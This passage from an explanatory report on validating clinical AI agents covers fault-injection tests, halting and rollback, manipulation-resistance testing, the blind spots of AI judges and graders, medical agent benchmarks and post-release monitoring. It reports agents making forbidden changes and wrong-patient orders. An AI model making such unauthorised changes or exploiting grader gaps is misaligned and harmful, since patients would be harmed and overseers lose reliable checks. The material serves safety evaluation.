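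But MedGuard relies on the record showing new orders immediately and on nobody else changing it. When the new order stayed hidden from MedGuard's first check, all four agents tested failed in all 60 trials. When another user added an equivalent order at the same time, an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B failed half the time. Both situations could arise in a busy clinic, so a tester should include them.

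In the same study, agents without MedGuard failed 32 to 68 percent of trials with faults like these, on tasks they could solve when nothing went wrong. All the models were small, so these rates are weak evidence about larger ones. Fault tests cover only the faults that somebody thought of, and they do not measure how often those faults occur in practice. If a tester plants wrong patient weights in 10 percent of records and real clinics have them in 0.5 percent, she has to adjust her results to the real rate before she can estimate how many patients the agent would harm.

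To test halting and rollback, the tester interrupts the sequence after every step and while a request is in transit. A 20-step sequence has at least 20 such points. If one of them is dangerous, as when a patient has stopped warfarin but not yet started apixaban, 300 halts at random steps would test it only about 15 times. To show a failure rate below 1 percent at every point, the tester needs 299 halts without a failure at each point, or 5,980 for 20 points. She can do this only for sequences she has seen, and an agent that plans its own steps may later produce a different sequence with a dangerous point she never tested.

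The tester can check scope with the simulated patients described earlier, but if the agent resists in all 2,995 conversations, she can conclude only that it resists attacks like hers. The 3/*n* bound applies to the population from which she drew her cases, and the attacks she invented are not a random sample of what patients and fraudsters will try. For stronger assurance, she has to test the gate, which applies the same numerical limit whatever the patient says.

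Shadow deployment can show how often real records contain the errors that a fault test simulates. But because the device's outputs do not affect care, shadow deployment does not test rollback, produce rejected prescriptions, or measure how quickly a nurse can reach a patient.

It is also slower than it looks. A clinic that makes 200 dose changes a week would produce 2,995 proposals in 15 weeks, but all from the same 140 patients. If the agent's errors depend mainly on the patient, the manufacturer would need about 22 clinics of that size to include 2,995 different patients.

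### Who grades the runs

All these calculations assume that the tester notices every failure. With thousands of runs, she will probably grade them with software, which misses some failures. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct runs of MedAgentBench tasks and made 416 copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six AI models then judged the faulty copies and the originals.

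| Grader | Share of planted errors it caught |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own grader | 91% |
| A rule-based checker | 71% |
| A majority of the six AI judges | 87% |
| The rule-based checker and the AI judges together | 97% |

The benchmark's grader performed best of any single method, yet it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. The orders in those runs were correct and showed no sign of the missing check, so the grader would have missed this fault however many runs it scored. The rule-based checker caught all 38 but missed every order with a wrong clinical code, and a majority of the AI judges caught all of those. Combining different methods helped much more than adding AI judges. The six judges together were only slightly better than the best one alone because their errors largely overlapped.

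AI judges need access to what the record returned to the agent. When Ghafouri gave them only the final answer, they flagged 56 percent of the correct runs and could not distinguish faulty runs from sound ones. With the full run, the only judge to miss any tenfold overdoses was MedGemma, which missed four of nine despite being tuned for medicine.

A tester can allow for a grader's random misses by requiring more clean runs. If the grader catches 97 percent of failures, she needs about 3,090 clean runs instead of 2,995. She also has to expect false alarms. Ghafouri calculates that if 1 percent of runs contain an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. People therefore have to review flagged runs before counting them as failures. The errors in this experiment were artificial and came one at a time, so detection rates for real errors may differ.

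### What medical agent benchmarks measure

Published benchmarks could save manufacturers work, but many of them mainly measure whether an agent finishes its task. MedAgentBench is the usual starting point. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues reported a best score of 69.67 percent, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. That model succeeded on 85 percent of the tasks that only required looking up information, but on just 54 percent of those that required an action. GPT-4.1 later reached 91 percent on a second version. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe this version as the same environment with a better program around the model, while *GRASP* (2026), a paper on agents that improve their own skills, describes it as adding multi-step decisions and safety protocols. If the tasks did change, the two overall scores are not comparable.

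Newer benchmarks are harder, and even the latest models do badly when they have to complete every action. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 tasks. Claude Opus 5 made the right diagnosis in 90.7 percent of them but completed the required clinical actions in only 44.1 percent. The strict standard requires the right diagnosis, every required action and every essential question. Claude Opus 5 met it in 29.4 percent of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra in 24.3 percent. A company that advertised such a model's diagnostic accuracy would reveal little about how the model acts.

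Some benchmarks also score dangerous behaviour. *HealthCraft* (2026), a set of emergency medicine tasks, applies a hard safety gate, and about one trial in three contained a safety-critical violation. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) combines PhysicianBench with two other sets of tasks. It keeps each benchmark's own completion score and adds seven scores for how the agent worked, including whether it verified important changes and stayed within its authority. A critical violation reduces the conduct score to zero, however well the agent did otherwise. If no independent evaluator is available, the agent gets no conduct score, which is better than assuming that it behaved well.

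| Benchmark | Tasks | Best published result | What it scores about risky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | 300 | 69.67%, and 91% on the second version | Whether the text of an order is correct |
| *PhysicianBench* | 100 | 46.3% on average, 28% in all three runs | Unsafe recommendations in written notes, within the overall score |
| *HealthCraft* | 195 | About 25% | Safety-critical violations |
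| *PatientAgentBench* | Conversations with patients | 99% on clinical safety (lowest agent 56%) | Invented actions, missing crisis advice and unsupervised medication instructions |
| *KlinikeBench* | 333 | 29.4% | Whether the required actions are complete |
| MedHarnessBench | 342 | Separate results for each set of tasks | Breaches of scope and other limits, and unverified changes |
| MedToolFault | 255 in the main test | 88.6% under faults, with MedGuard | Duplicates, wrong-patient orders and other forbidden changes |

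The percentages can't be ranked against each other because the tasks, models and scoring rules differ. MedToolFault's high figure, for example, comes from a small model on short tasks. But MedToolFault's results show why safety needs a separate score. With MedGuard, the success rate of an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B under faults rose from 7.6 to 13.5 percent, but the agent also made forbidden changes in 174 of the 202 trials that required an action, up from 125.

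None of these benchmarks appears to score whether anyone could have undone a wrong action in time. MedToolFault comes closest, since it tests recovery from a lost reply, but it does not test whether the agent can withdraw an order already sent. PhysicianBench would need new tools to test this, because its agents cannot cancel what they create. A manufacturer can use these benchmarks to find weak agents early, but it will have to build its own tests of reversibility, halting and rollback.

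### Where the criteria should come from

Lenz objects that the FDA's discussion paper does not explain how to write design inputs. The objection matters because it is hard to write a fixed requirement for generative AI devices, which the FDA acknowledges produce varied outputs and may change continuously.

The paper offers some help with grading a device's outputs but leaves open what the device must achieve. According to Innolitics, the FDA wants manufacturers to set methods and criteria in advance, take their scoring rules from clinical guidelines or validate them with experts, and use graders, whether human or AI, that are independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. Where no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician.

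Ordinary risk analysis can provide much of the answer for actions. The insulin criteria began with a hazard, a wrong injection, and a limit, *H*, on how often it may happen. Together with *H*, the share of errors that staff correct in time gave the highest acceptable error rate, which determined the number of runs. *H* was the main free choice, and Lenz's criticism applies to it because arithmetic cannot show whether 1 wrong injection in 10,000 is acceptable.

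The FDA's median clinician is one possible source for that number. In the study of retracted orders, clinicians placed 58 of every 100,000 orders on the wrong patient, and an agent would need about 5,200 independent orders without such an error to show that it does no worse. But an agent could match the clinicians' error rate and still do more harm. Different doctors make different mistakes, and they often notice and withdraw their own, while a faulty device may repeat one mistake with every patient whose record has the same feature and never detect it. An agent should therefore have to do better than the median clinician wherever its errors are harder to catch.

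Free text is harder to test. Ordinary software can check the dose in a message, but not whether the message "reassures the patient appropriately". A criterion for that has to depend on graders' judgement, and Lenz's objection still applies.

### Evidence before or after release

The other dispute is about how much of this evidence a manufacturer could gather once the device is in use. As Innolitics describes the FDA's options, a manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks against the original thresholds, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for gradual changes in performance. Innolitics has also proposed rerunning a test every night to detect whether a supplier has changed the underlying model without notice.

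A nightly test would catch large changes sooner than small ones. With 300 cases, it has a 95 percent chance on any one night of detecting a failure rate that has jumped to 1 in 100. If the rate has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance is only 26 percent. Running the same 300 cases each time would also miss any change that affects only other kinds of patients.

Monitoring is less useful when people cannot undo the harm it detects. As a rough example, suppose clinicians review a random 5 percent of a device's actions. On average, the device will have made 20 wrong actions by the time they see one. If it renews prescriptions for a cholesterol drug, staff can search the records for the other 19 and correct most of them before they do harm. If it starts thrombolytics, 20 patients will already have received the wrong treatment. Even if clinicians reviewed every action afterward, one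 patient would receive the wrong treatment before they caught the error.

The wait is longer when errors are rarer. At 1 error in 1,000 treatments, those 20 errors would take about 20,000 treatments to appear. A group of hospitals that gave 2,000 thrombolytics a year could use the device for ten years before a reviewer saw one of its mistakes.

Lenz points to earlier FDA guidance under which the agency may authorise a device while questions about its effectiveness remain, and answer them later with data from its use. Doubts about whether the insulin agent lowers glucose enough could reasonably wait for such data, but the guidance is a weaker precedent for doubts about whether anyone can stop the agent safely, which concern harm and should not wait. Lenz also notes that current quality rules require a new check after release when the design changes, whereas a generative AI device may get worse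 without any distinct change.

A manufacturer can have a clinician confirm each action before it takes effect and count the wrong proposals, which provides evidence from real use without all of this risk. Unlike shadow deployment, this lets correct actions reach patients, so the agent's next proposal responds to the dose the patient actually took. Staff also practise cancelling orders. The count will leave out errors the clinician misses, so the manufacturer still needs to plant errors to measure how many go unnoticed. At 2,000 thrombolytics a year, reaching 2,995 proposals without an error would take about 18 months, and the clinician should keep confirming every one until then.
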